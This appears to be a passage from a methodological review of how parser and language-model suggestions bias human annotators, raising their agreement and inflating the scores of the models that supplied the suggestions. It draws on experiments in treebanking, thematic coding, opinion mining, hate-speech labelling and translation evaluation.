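The Turbo and RBG parsers tied on the human-based standard, but Turbo won by 4.3 points on the Turbo-based standard and RBG won by 3.5 on the RBG-based one. A developer using either parser-based standard would have picked the parser that supplied its starting labels. A language model's score could be inflated in the same way when people make the answer key by correcting that model's output.

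Turbo scored 89.16 on the standard made from its own output and 84.42 on the one made from RBG's. Reviewers from the same group corrected the same sentences for both standards, so the difference of 4.7 points comes from which parser's output they started with. Berzak and colleagues call this parser-specific bias. For RBG it was 3.0 points.

Turbo's gain on the RBG-based standard shows bias that the parsers share. Turbo scored 84.42 on that standard and 82.29 on the human-based one, although the reviewers who made the RBG-based standard never saw Turbo's output. It could gain only because the two parsers, trained on the same treebank, gave the same output for 87% of words. The shared gain was 2.1 points for Turbo and 2.8 for RBG. If two raters corrected the output of different parsers, their agreement would be free of parser-specific bias but would still include the shared bias.

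The shared part is harder to interpret because the human-based standard also came from a review. A reviewer who sees another student's annotation can be anchored on it and leave mistakes uncorrected. Some of the gain may reflect errors in the human-based standard that the parsers avoided. The parser-specific figures don't have this problem, since they compare only the two parser-based standards.

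### What blind judges preferred

The fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from. Where the human-based and Turbo-based standards disagreed, judges preferred the human-based tag 64% of the time, the head 64% and the relation 62%. Against the RBG-based standard, the figures were 57%, 61% and 58%. All but the 57% for tags were statistically significant.

Berzak and colleagues then looked at the words where a reviewer had accepted a parser's label that differed from the human-based one. They separated labels that only one parser had produced from labels that both had produced. The table shows how often judges preferred the human-based label, with the number of cases in brackets.

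| Accepted label came from | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo only | 85% (48) | 79% (122) | 81% (109) |
| RBG only | 74% (42) | 78% (109) | 78% (108) |
| Both parsers | 52% (243) | 58% (424) | 52% (415) |

The human-based label was usually better when a reviewer had followed only one parser. When both parsers had given the same answer, judges had no clear preference on tags or relations and a modest preference on heads. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from the relatively few labels that only one parser had suggested.

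The loss was small overall. Judges preferred the human-based head about 284 times and the Turbo-based head about 160 times. If the preferred head is always the right one, the Turbo-based standard had 124 more wrong heads in roughly 7,000 words, a loss of 1.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives smaller losses for tags and relations and for the RBG-based standard. Turbo's own score, however, rose by almost seven points. Corrected labels can therefore be nearly as good as human-based ones and still substantially inflate the parser's score.

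An even split among judges can mean that both labels were defensible, or that people and parsers were wrong about equally often. If both labels were defensible, careful raters working alone could reasonably differ on these words, and a shared suggestion would hide the difference.

Berzak and colleagues proposed a compromise in which people review only the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate everything else from scratch. Fidditch similarly left uncertain phrases unattached. The compromise should save a lot of time with little loss of quality. But it would not make inter-rater agreement on the reviewed words easier to interpret, because the raters would still see the same suggested labels.

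### Agreement without a parser, and false disagreement

Berzak and colleagues measured agreement with no machine involved, using 300 sentences of *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank. Two students annotated each sentence from scratch. Two others then each reviewed one of the annotations, so the two versions stayed independent.

| | Tags | Heads | Heads and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
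| From scratch | 94.78% | 93.07% | 88.32% |
| After separate reviews | 95.65% | 94.17% | 90.33% |

Taggers had scored above 97% on this material for more than a decade, which is higher than the agreement between trained people. Berzak and colleagues concluded that tagging had passed the level of human agreement and that parsing had about reached it. But two annotators can each be right more often than they agree. If each is right on 97.8% of words and their errors fall on different words, they agree on only about 95.6%. A tagger that scores 97% could still be slightly less accurate than either of them. The taggers were also scored against a standard that people had made by correcting a tagger's output.

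A shared suggestion can also create disagreement. In one of Berzak and colleagues' examples, "help" in "you need help" was labeled a verb, and the reviewer changed the label to noun. Suppose a second reviewer leaves it as a verb. The two now disagree, though both would have chosen noun without a suggested label. This is the mixed pair in the uptake model, and it can make the agreement measured in a correction task too low.

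### Why the 1993 and 2016 results differ

Marcus and colleagues found corrected labels more accurate than labels made from scratch, and Berzak and colleagues found them worse. The number of checks is probably the most important of several differences between the experiments that could explain the conflict. In the 1993 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, one person tagged the from-scratch text in a single pass, while for the corrected text a person corrected the tagger's output. Berzak and colleagues had a second person review the from-scratch labels, so every set of labels had two passes. Their result shows that two people do better than a parser and one person, though using two people costs more. It does not show that one person working from scratch does better than one person correcting a parser. A project that can afford only one person per text is closer to the 1993 comparison.

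The 1993 annotators were also better prepared for correcting than for tagging by hand. They had 15 hours of training in correcting and 6 in tagging by hand, and they all tagged by hand first, so they were more experienced by the time they corrected. The students in the later experiment had months of practice at both annotating and reviewing. When they annotated from scratch, their agreement on tags was two points above the 1993 figure before any review. The texts differed too, but Berzak and colleagues think that experience explains at least part of the gap. Some of the benefit credited to the tagger in 1993 may therefore have been due to the annotators' inexperience at tagging by hand.

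The two teams also judged quality differently. For the 1993 benchmark, the researchers converted the existing tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American texts, to the Penn scheme and corrected them by hand. Correcting existing tags is dependent verification, and the tagger had also learned from Brown Corpus tags. An old error could therefore survive in both the tagger's output and the answer key, and an annotator who accepted it would be marked right. The other team's blind ranking avoids this problem, but its judges had trained alongside the annotators and may have shared their habits. Those habits would presumably have favoured the human-based labels everywhere, yet the judges barely preferred those labels where the two parsers agreed.

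### Higher agreement at the same accuracy

A later Czech experiment removed the problems of order and practice. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators work both from scratch and by correcting a parser's output, in balanced pairs, and nobody saw the same text twice. For the gold standard, the people who wrote the guidelines compared all four versions of each text, two from each method, and settled the differences. An error that both correctors had copied from the parser could therefore remain in the gold standard only if both annotators working from scratch had made it too.

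Mikulová and colleagues compared correcting a parser's output with annotating from scratch, which took almost 1.7 times as long. Without any other aids, labelled attachment accuracy was 95.0% for corrected text and 94.5% for text annotated from scratch, a difference within the margin of error. But annotators agreed more on the relation labels when correcting the parser's output, with a kappa of 0.99 compared with 0.96 from scratch. The researchers attribute this to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgements, and they recommend using a parser because quality did not suffer.

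By a rough calculation from their figures, annotators who corrected the parser shared about two thirds of their labelling errors. They chose the right head but the wrong relation on about 1.5% of words. If two of them had made these errors on different words, they would have disagreed on about 3% of relations, but their kappa of 0.99 corresponds to disagreement on only about 1%. Because the published kappas are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about half to 85%. Annotators working from scratch would have disagreed on about 4% of relations if they had made their errors on different words, and their kappa corresponds to 3.8%, so their errors hardly overlapped. The parser reduced the number of labelling errors slightly, if at all, and led annotators to share most of the remaining ones, which a comparison between annotators therefore can't detect.

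Another condition in the same experiment also reached a kappa of 0.99, but without a parser. Annotators worked from scratch with automatic rule checks and could see an existing human analysis of each sentence's meaning. Their accuracy was 96.8%, almost two points higher than that of the annotators who had only the parser, even though kappa was the same. Both annotators had the same aids, however, which may also have led them to make some of the same errors.

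In an earlier study of a small sample of Norwegian sentences, Skjærholt found that agreement on relations rose from 96.0% to 96.5% and then 97.1% as the parser improved, while agreement on heads stayed about the same. Skjærholt noted that higher agreement could mean that the analyses were better or that the parser had biased the annotators more.

The Czech team planned to use a parser for about two million words of the Prague Dependency Treebank. The finished treebank has syntactic labels on 3.4 million words, and Mikulová, Mírovský and colleagues (2026), in *Prague Dependency Treebank*, describe all of its annotation as manual. A reader who sees only the word "manual" could easily assume that the annotators worked without a parser's help.

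Some recent projects try to give annotators different starting points. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025) worked on an Alsatian dialect with two annotators, who each corrected a different tool's output for the same sentence. One of the tools was the language model Mistral Large. The annotators then discussed their differences and agreed on a common version. For every tool, this version matched the suggestions less often than either annotator's own version had, by about two to five points for tags. Nobody annotated from scratch, so the study can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. But during the discussions, the annotators did remove suggested labels that one of them had accepted, because the other had started from different output and disagreed.

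## Coding themes in conversations and comments with a language model's help

Themes leave more room for disagreement than grammatical labels, on which trained linguists can usually agree. Social scientists who study interviews or comments write a codebook, which is a list of themes with definitions, and people tag each passage with the themes that apply. In one codebook that Schroeder and colleagues used for conversations about COVID-19, an example of a healthcare provider acting as a factor in a health decision is a speaker who got information from a doctor, did not trust it to be up to date and never had the vaccine. A careful reader could object that the doctor had no influence, or add the tags for mistrust and for not vaccinating.

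### When disagreement is information

Two people who tag that passage differently may both have read it properly. Frenda and colleagues survey research that treats such differences as data in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*. Perspectivists keep each rater's labels instead of merging them, because raters often disagree systematically, even on tasks that look objective. If 60% of careful readers see mistrust in a passage and 40% don't, the split is a finding about the passage.

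Disagreement can also reveal a mistake in the instructions. The same codebook uses one sentence, about a church that helped someone find childcare, as its example for both civic organisations and fear of the virus. If annotators relied on the example for fear of the virus, their disagreements about that code could have helped the researchers find the mistake.

Some disagreement is inconsistency, though. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, tag dialogues with 20 techniques of social influence. Each person tagged 30 of the dialogues again a few weeks later. Alpha was about 0.32 between different people and 0.44 between the same person's two attempts. By that measure, people disagreed with their own earlier tags about four fifths as much as they disagreed with each other. Some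 had presumably changed their minds as they learned the task, but much of what looks like a difference in viewpoint may be noise.

Showing raters the same suggested label can remove both noise in their labels and real differences in their judgment. Agreement rises in either case, so it is harder to interpret in thematic coding than in any other kind of task.

### An experiment with 400 quotes

Schroeder and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They took 200 quotes from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 about COVID-19 resources and vaccine decisions, and 200 from conversations in Boston about problems in marginalised communities. The New York codebook had 20 tags and the Boston codebook 41. Crowdworkers tagged about 20 quotes each, and in every condition five people tagged each quote.

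One New York group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw tags from GPT-4, each in a different form:

- a line of text below the quote, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line, with a heading that attributed the tags to AI
- highlighted boxes on the form itself

A fifth New York group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In Boston, one group worked alone and another saw GPT-4's tags as text.

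The preprint gives 410 annotators, while the published abstract by Schroeder and colleagues gives 350. The lower number matches the design, because seven groups each tagged 200 quotes five times, for a total of 7,000 annotations, and each person tagged 20 quotes. The higher number may include 35 pilot participants and replacements for annotators who did not finish.

The next table shows how often New York annotators chose the tags that GPT-4 had produced. The unassisted group never saw those tags, so its figures measure how often people and GPT-4 agreed independently.

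| Annotators who chose GPT-4's tag | No suggestions | GPT-4's tags shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion. When annotators saw Llama's tags instead, a majority chose 65% of them. Attributing the tags to AI did not notably change how helpful people found them.

A majority vote makes the change look bigger than it was for individuals. If five people each independently choose a tag 45% of the time, a majority chooses it 41% of the time, but raising the individual rate to 72% raises the majority rate to 86%. The figures in the table imply that the average annotator chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's tags without seeing them, and between 65% and 78% after seeing them. In the uptake model, this puts u between about 0.24 and 0.68. Even with highlighted boxes, 62% of the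 suggested tags were declined by at least one of the five annotators.

### What the "full consensus" figures measure

Schroeder and colleagues also describe the rise from 8% to 38% as a rise in "full consensus", which their appendix defines as the share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators also chose. The term sounds as if it covers all decisions on which the five agreed, but the measure leaves out tags that all five rejected and tags that all five chose but GPT-4 hadn't suggested. Rejections make up most of the agreement in a task like this. Unassisted majorities chose a tag in only 334 of the 4,000 possible quote-tag pairs.

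The experiment did not directly measure agreement among raters who saw suggestions. The researchers calculated alpha only in the pilot, where nobody saw suggestions, and it was low to medium depending on the tag. Their statement that shared suggestions raise reliability therefore rests on an argument about the procedure.

Agreement on GPT-4's tags probably rose when annotators had assistance, but the published overlap figures are also consistent with a fall. They imply that two unassisted annotators made the same decision about one of these tags between 48% and 84% of the time, and two assisted annotators between 62% and 80%. The 84% would require that whenever most of the five annotators left a tag out, all of them did, which is unlikely.

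### More confident, but no faster

Annotators who saw GPT-4's tags took 66 to 79 seconds per annotation on average, compared with 54 seconds for unassisted annotators in New York, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected the suggestions to save time. Assisted annotators may have spent some of the extra time on an additional question that asked them to rate the suggestions.

Assisted annotators in New York felt more confident and thought they understood the task and the community better. They did no better or worse on test questions, which annotators failed 11.6% of the time overall. These questions used quotes on which nearly everyone in the pilot had agreed, so they could be used to check whether annotators were paying attention, but not whether they still judged difficult quotes for themselves.

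### Scoring a model on labels it suggested

The researchers then used the majority labels as a gold standard and scored the models against them with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of the model's tags that are in the gold standard, and recall is the share of the gold standard's tags that the model found.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, majorities of unassisted annotators gave the tag for basing health decisions on data to 4 quotes. The published scores imply that GPT-4 gave it to 18, including all 4 of those. Measured against the unassisted majorities, GPT-4's recall is 4/4, its precision is 4/18 and its F1 is 0.36. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's tags as text, majorities gave the tag to 19 quotes, 15 of which were among GPT-4's 18. Against these majorities, the same GPT-4 tags have a precision of 15/18, a recall of 15/19 and an F1 of 0.81.

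GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York tags was 0.47 when scored against unassisted labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, the same comparison gave 0.44 and 0.79. GPT-4's score rose most on the tag for health education by community organisations, from 0.20 to 0.76, and did not rise on the tag for discussion of a post-pandemic future, where it was already 0.81.

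The uptake model predicts this pattern. Suggestions raise the match rate from m to u + (1−u)m, an increase of u(1−m), so the rate rises most where people would have agreed with the language model least. In the earlier example, raters are right 80% of the time, the suggestion is right 70% of the time and m is 0.62. If u is 0.6, the measured match rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.62, or 0.85. If the suggestions came from a coin flip, it would still be 0.80. Setting m to 0.47 at the same uptake happens to give the 0.79 that Schroeder and colleagues found, but their figures are F1 scores rather than match rates and their labels were majority votes, so this doesn't show that individual uptake was 0.6.

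Inflation also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of those made by the first model and the raters. The table shows how often each model matches a single rater's labels at u = 0.6.

| Labels used for scoring | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Each model scored on labels it suggested | 0.85 | 0.90 |
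| Both scored on labels the weaker model suggested | 0.85 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the gap between the models shrinks from 12 points to 5. In the third, the worse model scores 16 points higher. Likewise, each parser in Berzak and colleagues' experiment got the top score on the gold standard made from its own output.

Real models probably do not make independent errors. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's tags, its average F1 was 0.62, well above either model's score against tags from unassisted people. Labels made with one model's help may therefore inflate other models' scores too.

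### A rare motive that became a common one

The jump from 4 to 19 quotes changes what a social scientist would conclude. In the unassisted labels, basing decisions on data was the least common of the three personal motives for vaccine decisions, but in the assisted labels it tied for second with wanting to get back to normal. A health department planning a campaign might draw different lessons from the two versions.

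Majorities of annotators also applied the tag to 19 quotes, more than the 18 for which GPT-4 had suggested it. Another table in the preprint gives 12 for GPT-4, which does not fit the published scores but is also below 19. With either count, majorities must have applied the tag to some quotes for which GPT-4 had not suggested it. The numbers are small, but they would make sense if annotators learned from the suggestions to read the category more broadly. In that case the uptake model understates the suggestions' influence, because it assumes that a rater who doesn't adopt a suggestion judges as if there had been none.

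Schroeder and colleagues raise a similar possibility for health education, where GPT-4 and unassisted annotators seldom chose the same quotes. GPT-4 may use the same name for a different concept, and annotators who see its tags may then move towards that concept. High agreement afterwards would show that the annotators share a definition, but it might not be the one in the researcher's codebook.

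### Studies that measured agreement

A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi and colleagues (2024) had specialists assign topics to documents about AI policy in India. The similarity between the specialists' assignments and the model's rose from 43.9% when they worked alone to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted that design and also measured agreement between people. Six analysts assigned topics to sections of 12 school improvement plans from Missouri. They worked without suggestions, then with a language model's suggestions, and finally with suggestions plus a warning about anchoring. The plans rotated so that different analysts covered each one under each condition.

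| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |

The warning made little difference. Treating the percentages as match rates gives a u of about 0.41 with suggestions and 0.37 with the warning, compared with about 0.49 for the experts in Choi and colleagues' study. Both 0.57 and 0.71 are fair to good by the rule of thumb from medicine that Banerjee and colleagues give, but a reviewer would probably find 0.71 more convincing.

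Adoption figures need the same correction before they can be used to measure deference. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that experts adopted 60% of the details an AI had extracted, and that this cut their extraction time by 25%. That 60% includes details the experts would have found on their own. If they would have found 40% of the AI's details anyway, u was only a third.

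An earlier stage of the school study suggests that a model can also narrow the list of possible themes, and raters can't later disagree about a theme that was left out of the codebook. Before assigning any topics, the analysts worked in pairs to draw up lists from another 11 plans. The pair without suggestions listed 15 topics, the pair with suggestions listed 8, and the pair with both suggestions and the warning listed 11. All six analysts then discussed the lists and settled on 13 topics, five of which were missing from the model's list. With two people per list, the differences between the pairs' lists could easily reflect who was in each pair.

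### Practice as a rival explanation

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in agreement on more openly subjective material. Annotators labelled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. They worked alone in the first round, and in the second the same people corrected labels from a language model. The second round produced "much higher agreement", and it also changed the distribution of labels and how they were combined.

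The model's own labels did not shift similarly between rounds, so differences in the second round's comments are a less likely explanation. Francis and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made annotators converge and reduced their subjectivity.

However, the annotators had already practiced for a full round before they saw suggestions. They may have agreed more because they had settled on a common reading of the categories, as raters often do. The model's stable labels can't rule out this explanation, because a model does not gain practice between rounds.

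Practice alone does not always have that effect. The 25 annotators in Markiewicz and colleagues' study, who never saw suggestions, tagged their first 30 dialogues again after tagging about 175 others. Their average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, but alpha between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant.

By contrast, *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found higher agreement when two annotators scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their scores had correlated only weakly at first, but the second time the correlation was 0.678, higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Part of the rise may come from how the texts were selected, because they included some on which the annotators had originally differed by more than 50 points. Agreement on such texts tends to improve on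 a second attempt even if nobody has learned anything. Still, practice could plausibly account for some of the rise in the housing study, and only a group that did both rounds without the model's help could show how much.

Akter and colleagues' analysts also worked alone first, so practice could also explain the rise in their kappa. But steady practice should have raised agreement again in the third condition, unless the warning cancelled the gain, and agreement did not rise further. The analysts' labels also moved about 19 points closer to the model's, which practice would explain only if experience led the analysts to the same answers independently.

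### Was the model the better coder?

The suggestions could plausibly have improved the labels. The crowdworkers in New York were new to the codebook and could easily have overlooked one of its 20 tags, so a suggestion might have pointed them to a theme they would have accepted if they had noticed it. If so, the unassisted labels were the poor gold standard, and GPT-4's original score of 0.47 was too low rather than its later score of 0.79 too high. This argument is stronger now than at the time of the experiment, because current models would probably apply the codebook better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

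Other research gives it some support. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which language models estimate a group's collective view better than human annotators, and limits beyond which human judgement remains essential. But *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2025) found that GPT-4's labels were generally good but varied significantly in quality between tasks, even within one dataset. A model's good record on other tasks therefore doesn't show that it was right about vaccine motives. The similarity between GPT-4's and Llama's tags doesn't show this either, since two models can misread a text in the same way.

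Rising agreement doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. The annotators' view that the suggestions were helpful doesn't show it either, since people who had deferred to a wrong tag would presumably say the same. Better evidence would come from people who know the material and have not seen the suggestions. The community workers in New York fit this description, because they wrote the codebook and had also used it to tag quotes from the conversations. Where their tags cover the same quotes, a researcher could compare them with the unassisted labels, the assisted labels and GPT-4's own. If the assisted labels came closest to the workers' tags, the suggestions would have helped people apply the codebook as its makers intended.

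Where no such tags exist, new judges could choose between the assisted and unassisted versions without knowing which is which, as the judges in the parser experiment did. They could start with the roughly 15 quotes that gained the tag for basing decisions on data. If the speakers clearly mention research or evidence, the unassisted annotators missed that theme. Deliberately wrong suggestions would test deference more directly, because an annotator who uses suggestions only to notice overlooked themes should reject them.

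### When no coder is right

Even a much better model would not solve the problem for passages that careful readers interpret differently. For example, 60% of readers working alone might see mistrust of the vaccine in a quote. The table shows what happens to such a quote at u = 0.6 when the model suggests the tag, and when the model omits it and annotators treat the omission as a suggestion not to apply it.

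| | Annotators who choose the tag | Majority of five chooses it | Two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 60% | 68% | 48% |
| Model suggests the tag | 84% | 97% | 27% |
| Model leaves it out | 24% | 9% | 36% |

Either way, annotators agree more than they would without the model's suggestion, and that suggestion almost determines the result. Keeping every annotator's labels, as perspectivists recommend, no longer preserves the original split, because the share who saw no mistrust falls from 40% to 16% in the second row. A researcher who later wanted to know who those readers were, or why they read the passage that way, could not identify most of them from the labels.

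The test for such passages is whether the assisted labels reproduce the range of answers that a larger group gives without suggestions. In Schroeder and colleagues' pilot, 15 people tagged the same New York quotes and 20 tagged the same Boston ones, enough to distinguish a fairly even split from near-unanimity. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing a model's confidence, or several alternative tags, might reduce the convergence. Annotators would then at least see that the passage allows more than one reading, although they would all still start from the same list.

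## Studies in which suggestions changed agreement little

In the four studies below, researchers compared raters with and without suggestions and concluded that the suggestions introduced little or no bias. Agreement changed little in two of the studies. It rose sharply in the other two, where the researchers based their conclusion on separate tests for bias.

### Experts who mark the steps of a diagnosis

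Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, chose a task that is difficult even for specialists. University students had diagnosed a fictional patient or looked for the cause of a fictional pupil's behaviour, and had explained their reasoning in short German texts. Annotators marked the passages where a student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated evidence or drew a conclusion. A passage could be any length, so annotators also had to decide where it began and ended.

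Five experts annotated the medical texts and four the teaching texts. All had already annotated a first set without suggestions. For the new texts, three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts saw suggestions from a neural network, while the other two in each field never did. Those who saw suggestions were told to accept one only if it matched what they would have marked anyway. The network was mediocre, with an F1 of 0.63 on medical texts and 0.55 on teaching texts, and the experts accepted a little over half of its suggestions.

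The table gives alpha for three kinds of pair. The "before" columns come from the first set, when nobody had suggestions. The "during" columns average the three rounds in which the assisted experts all saw suggestions from the same network.

| Pair | Medicine, before | Medicine, during | Teaching, before | Teaching, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the unassisted group | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
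| One from each group | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Both in the assisted group | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The middle row is the most informative because only one member of each pair saw the suggestions, so a shared suggestion can't explain their agreement. In the uptake model, their agreement is um + (1−u)a, which has no term for two people adopting the same suggested label. If the suggestions had drawn experts towards labels that their colleagues would not choose, agreement would have been lower in these mixed pairs than in the unassisted pairs. It was about the same, which is good evidence that the suggestions did not pull annotators far from ordinary expert judgement. Schulz and colleagues concluded that the bias was negligible.

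The mixed pairs also help explain the rise to 0.78 in teaching. The assisted experts did not move closer to the unassisted ones, as they should have if the suggestions had simply made labels more accurate, so the extra 0.08 probably came from something only the assisted pair shared. In the four rounds with suggestions, the assisted pair's alpha was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of the mixed pairs, but in two later rounds without them it was only 0.01 and 0.03 higher. This pattern is consistent with modest shared anchoring, although it comes from a single pair of people. The medical figures do not show it.

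Schulz and colleagues did find that annotators leaned towards the predicted labels. Before the experiment, the assisted and unassisted groups agreed with the network about equally. While suggestions were on screen, the assisted group's alpha with the network was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than the unassisted group's. In teaching the difference faded when the suggestions stopped, but in medicine some of it persisted. The two groups used each label almost equally often.

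If we treat these alphas as match rates, u is only about 0.2 in both fields. With u that low, the uptake model predicts little change in agreement. In teaching it predicts a fall, because the network's labels agreed with the unassisted experts' labels much less than those experts' labels agreed with each other. Agreement between the assisted experts rose instead, which suggests that they accepted suggestions selectively rather than at random.

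In a later round, each assisted expert saw suggestions from a personal network trained on that expert's own earlier labels. Agreement between the assisted teaching experts dropped to 0.72. Schulz and colleagues attribute this drop to different networks biasing the annotators in different directions, which is hard to reconcile with their view that bias was negligible. But agreement between the two unassisted teaching experts also fell, to 0.67, so these texts may have been harder.

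### Students who sort tweets about Covid-19 measures

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, recruited 21 social science students with no training beyond written guidelines, because experts might resist suggestions that novices would accept. The students sorted German tweets into four categories: unrelated to government measures against the pandemic, neutral comment on them, support, or opposition. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. One group saw no suggestions, one saw suggestions from a fixed model, and one saw suggestions from a model that kept learning from each student's own labels in the second half of the task.

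Each student labelled 140 new tweets and 60 check tweets whose correct labels four experts had already decided. The table shows the results on the check tweets, with agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Group | Kappa | Students' accuracy | Suggestions that matched the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.48 | 71% | – |
| Fixed model | 0.78 | 91% | 97% |
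| Updated model | 0.65 | 83% | 94% |

Suggestions clearly changed agreement here. The study counts as reassuring because accuracy rose too and because the students went on correcting the model.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the check tweets came from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets the researchers had used to train the model. The suggestions were therefore nearly always right on them. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion unread would have scored 97% or 94% on the check tweets, higher than the average of either assisted group. One student in the third group accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second per tweet, and the researchers removed that student's labels.

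The fixed-model group's 91% corresponds to a u of about 0.77, if students otherwise performed as well as those working alone. If they had followed suggestions as often on tweets where the model was right 68% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 69%, slightly lower than without suggestions.

They probably followed suggestions less often on the new tweets. Among 980 of these, students with the fixed model made 288 corrections of the three main kinds:

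- They changed 99 tweets from comment to unrelated.
- They changed 101 from support to comment or unrelated.
- They changed 88 from comment to support or opposition.

At an accuracy of 68%, the model would have been wrong on about 314 tweets, so the number of corrections is plausible. Some errors were also easy to spot. One tweet was about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip, and the model labelled it as a comment on government measures, apparently because it contained the word "measures". But no expert had labelled the new tweets, so nobody knows how many of the corrections were right or how many errors the students missed.

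Beck, Lee and colleagues also checked whether students became more trusting over time and found no increase. The fixed-model group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. The suggestions could still have influenced students by a constant amount from the start. If a student is right 71% of the time, a model is right 68% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they would choose the same label on only about half of the tweets. An acceptance rate above 70% therefore suggests a u of roughly 0.4.

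The mix of labels also changed. Students working alone called 40% of tweets unrelated and 35% comments, while those with the fixed model called 33% unrelated and 42% comments. The model's most common mistake was to label unrelated tweets as comments, so anchoring would produce this shift. But the experts, labelling their own 200 tweets, also used "comment" more and "unrelated" less than the students working alone. The students with the model may have moved towards the experts' reading of the categories, towards the model's mistakes, or both. The design can't separate these explanations because the model was trained on the experts' labels.

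### Hateful posts that combine text and image

In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared rater agreement with and without hints while building a dataset of posts whose meaning depends on the picture and caption together. For example, a caption about weeds among white roses can be harmless alone but racist beside a particular photograph. Ten graduate students with backgrounds in psychology or sociology labelled the posts, three to a post, as "not hateful" or one of five kinds of hate. The hints, shown next to each post, were two language models' labels and explanations, one for the text alone and one for the image alone.

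Fleiss' kappa was 0.59 when students labelled posts with these hints, and 0.57 when the same students then labelled 500 new posts without hints. After filtering, it was 0.94 in both cases. Sun and colleagues concluded that the hints had a negligible effect.

Unlike suggestions in the usual sense, the hints did not include the final label. In the test set of the finished dataset, about 39% of posts have a final label that contradicts the rule "hateful if either part is hateful". Annotators therefore often had to judge something the hints did not cover, which is a good reason to expect a small effect.

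The comparison is still weak, because the students who worked without hints had already judged an average of about 2,600 posts each with hints (8,802 posts, with three annotators per post). They may have learned the models' labeling patterns and kept following them, as the medical experts in Schulz and colleagues' study seem to have done after their suggestions stopped. Practice could also have raised agreement on the fresh posts. Either way, agreement among people who had never seen hints might have been below 0.57, which would make the effect of hints larger than 0.02.

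The identical 0.94 is weak evidence about bias, because the filter favoured posts on which raters agreed. If three people labelled posts by tossing coins, they would be unanimous on a quarter of them, and a researcher who kept only those posts would report perfect agreement. Sun and colleagues' filter dropped 2,593 of 8,438 posts for lack of consensus. They write that a two-to-one majority was enough to keep a post, but a kappa of 0.94 allows such splits on only about 5% of posts, so the filter must have removed most of the posts with split votes.

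The researchers also removed 276 posts on which the human majority differed from the intended label, which came from the prompt that generated the post or from its original source. This discarded cases in which people overruled the machine. To detect anchoring, the researchers would have needed to label the same posts with and without hints and see whether the labels moved towards the hints.

### Translation errors marked in advance

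Translation researchers have tested suggestions more thoroughly. Much of this work serves WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems with the help of human evaluation. In the protocol that Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Error Span Annotation*, an annotator highlights each faulty stretch of a translation, called an error span, grades it as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, added a machine's suggestions:

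1. A program that prompts GPT-4 reads the source text and the translation and marks suspected errors as minor or major.
2. The annotator sees these marks and can delete them, move them, change their grade or add others.
3. The annotator scores the translation, without a suggested score.

The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to judge translations of 207 English passages. The translations came from 13 sources, one of them human. The researchers compared the results with those from the unassisted protocol on the same material.

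Time per error span fell from 71 seconds to 31. Time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52, because the assisted annotators ended up with over three times as many marks, 1.63 per passage against 0.45. The program had supplied 1.51 of them before anyone started. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes the larger number of marks as better recall, but some or all of the extra marks could be false. The unassisted figure also depends on who does the work. When Kocmi and colleagues had a second group annotate the same translations without suggestions, that group marked 1.00 errors per passage, more than twice as many as the first.

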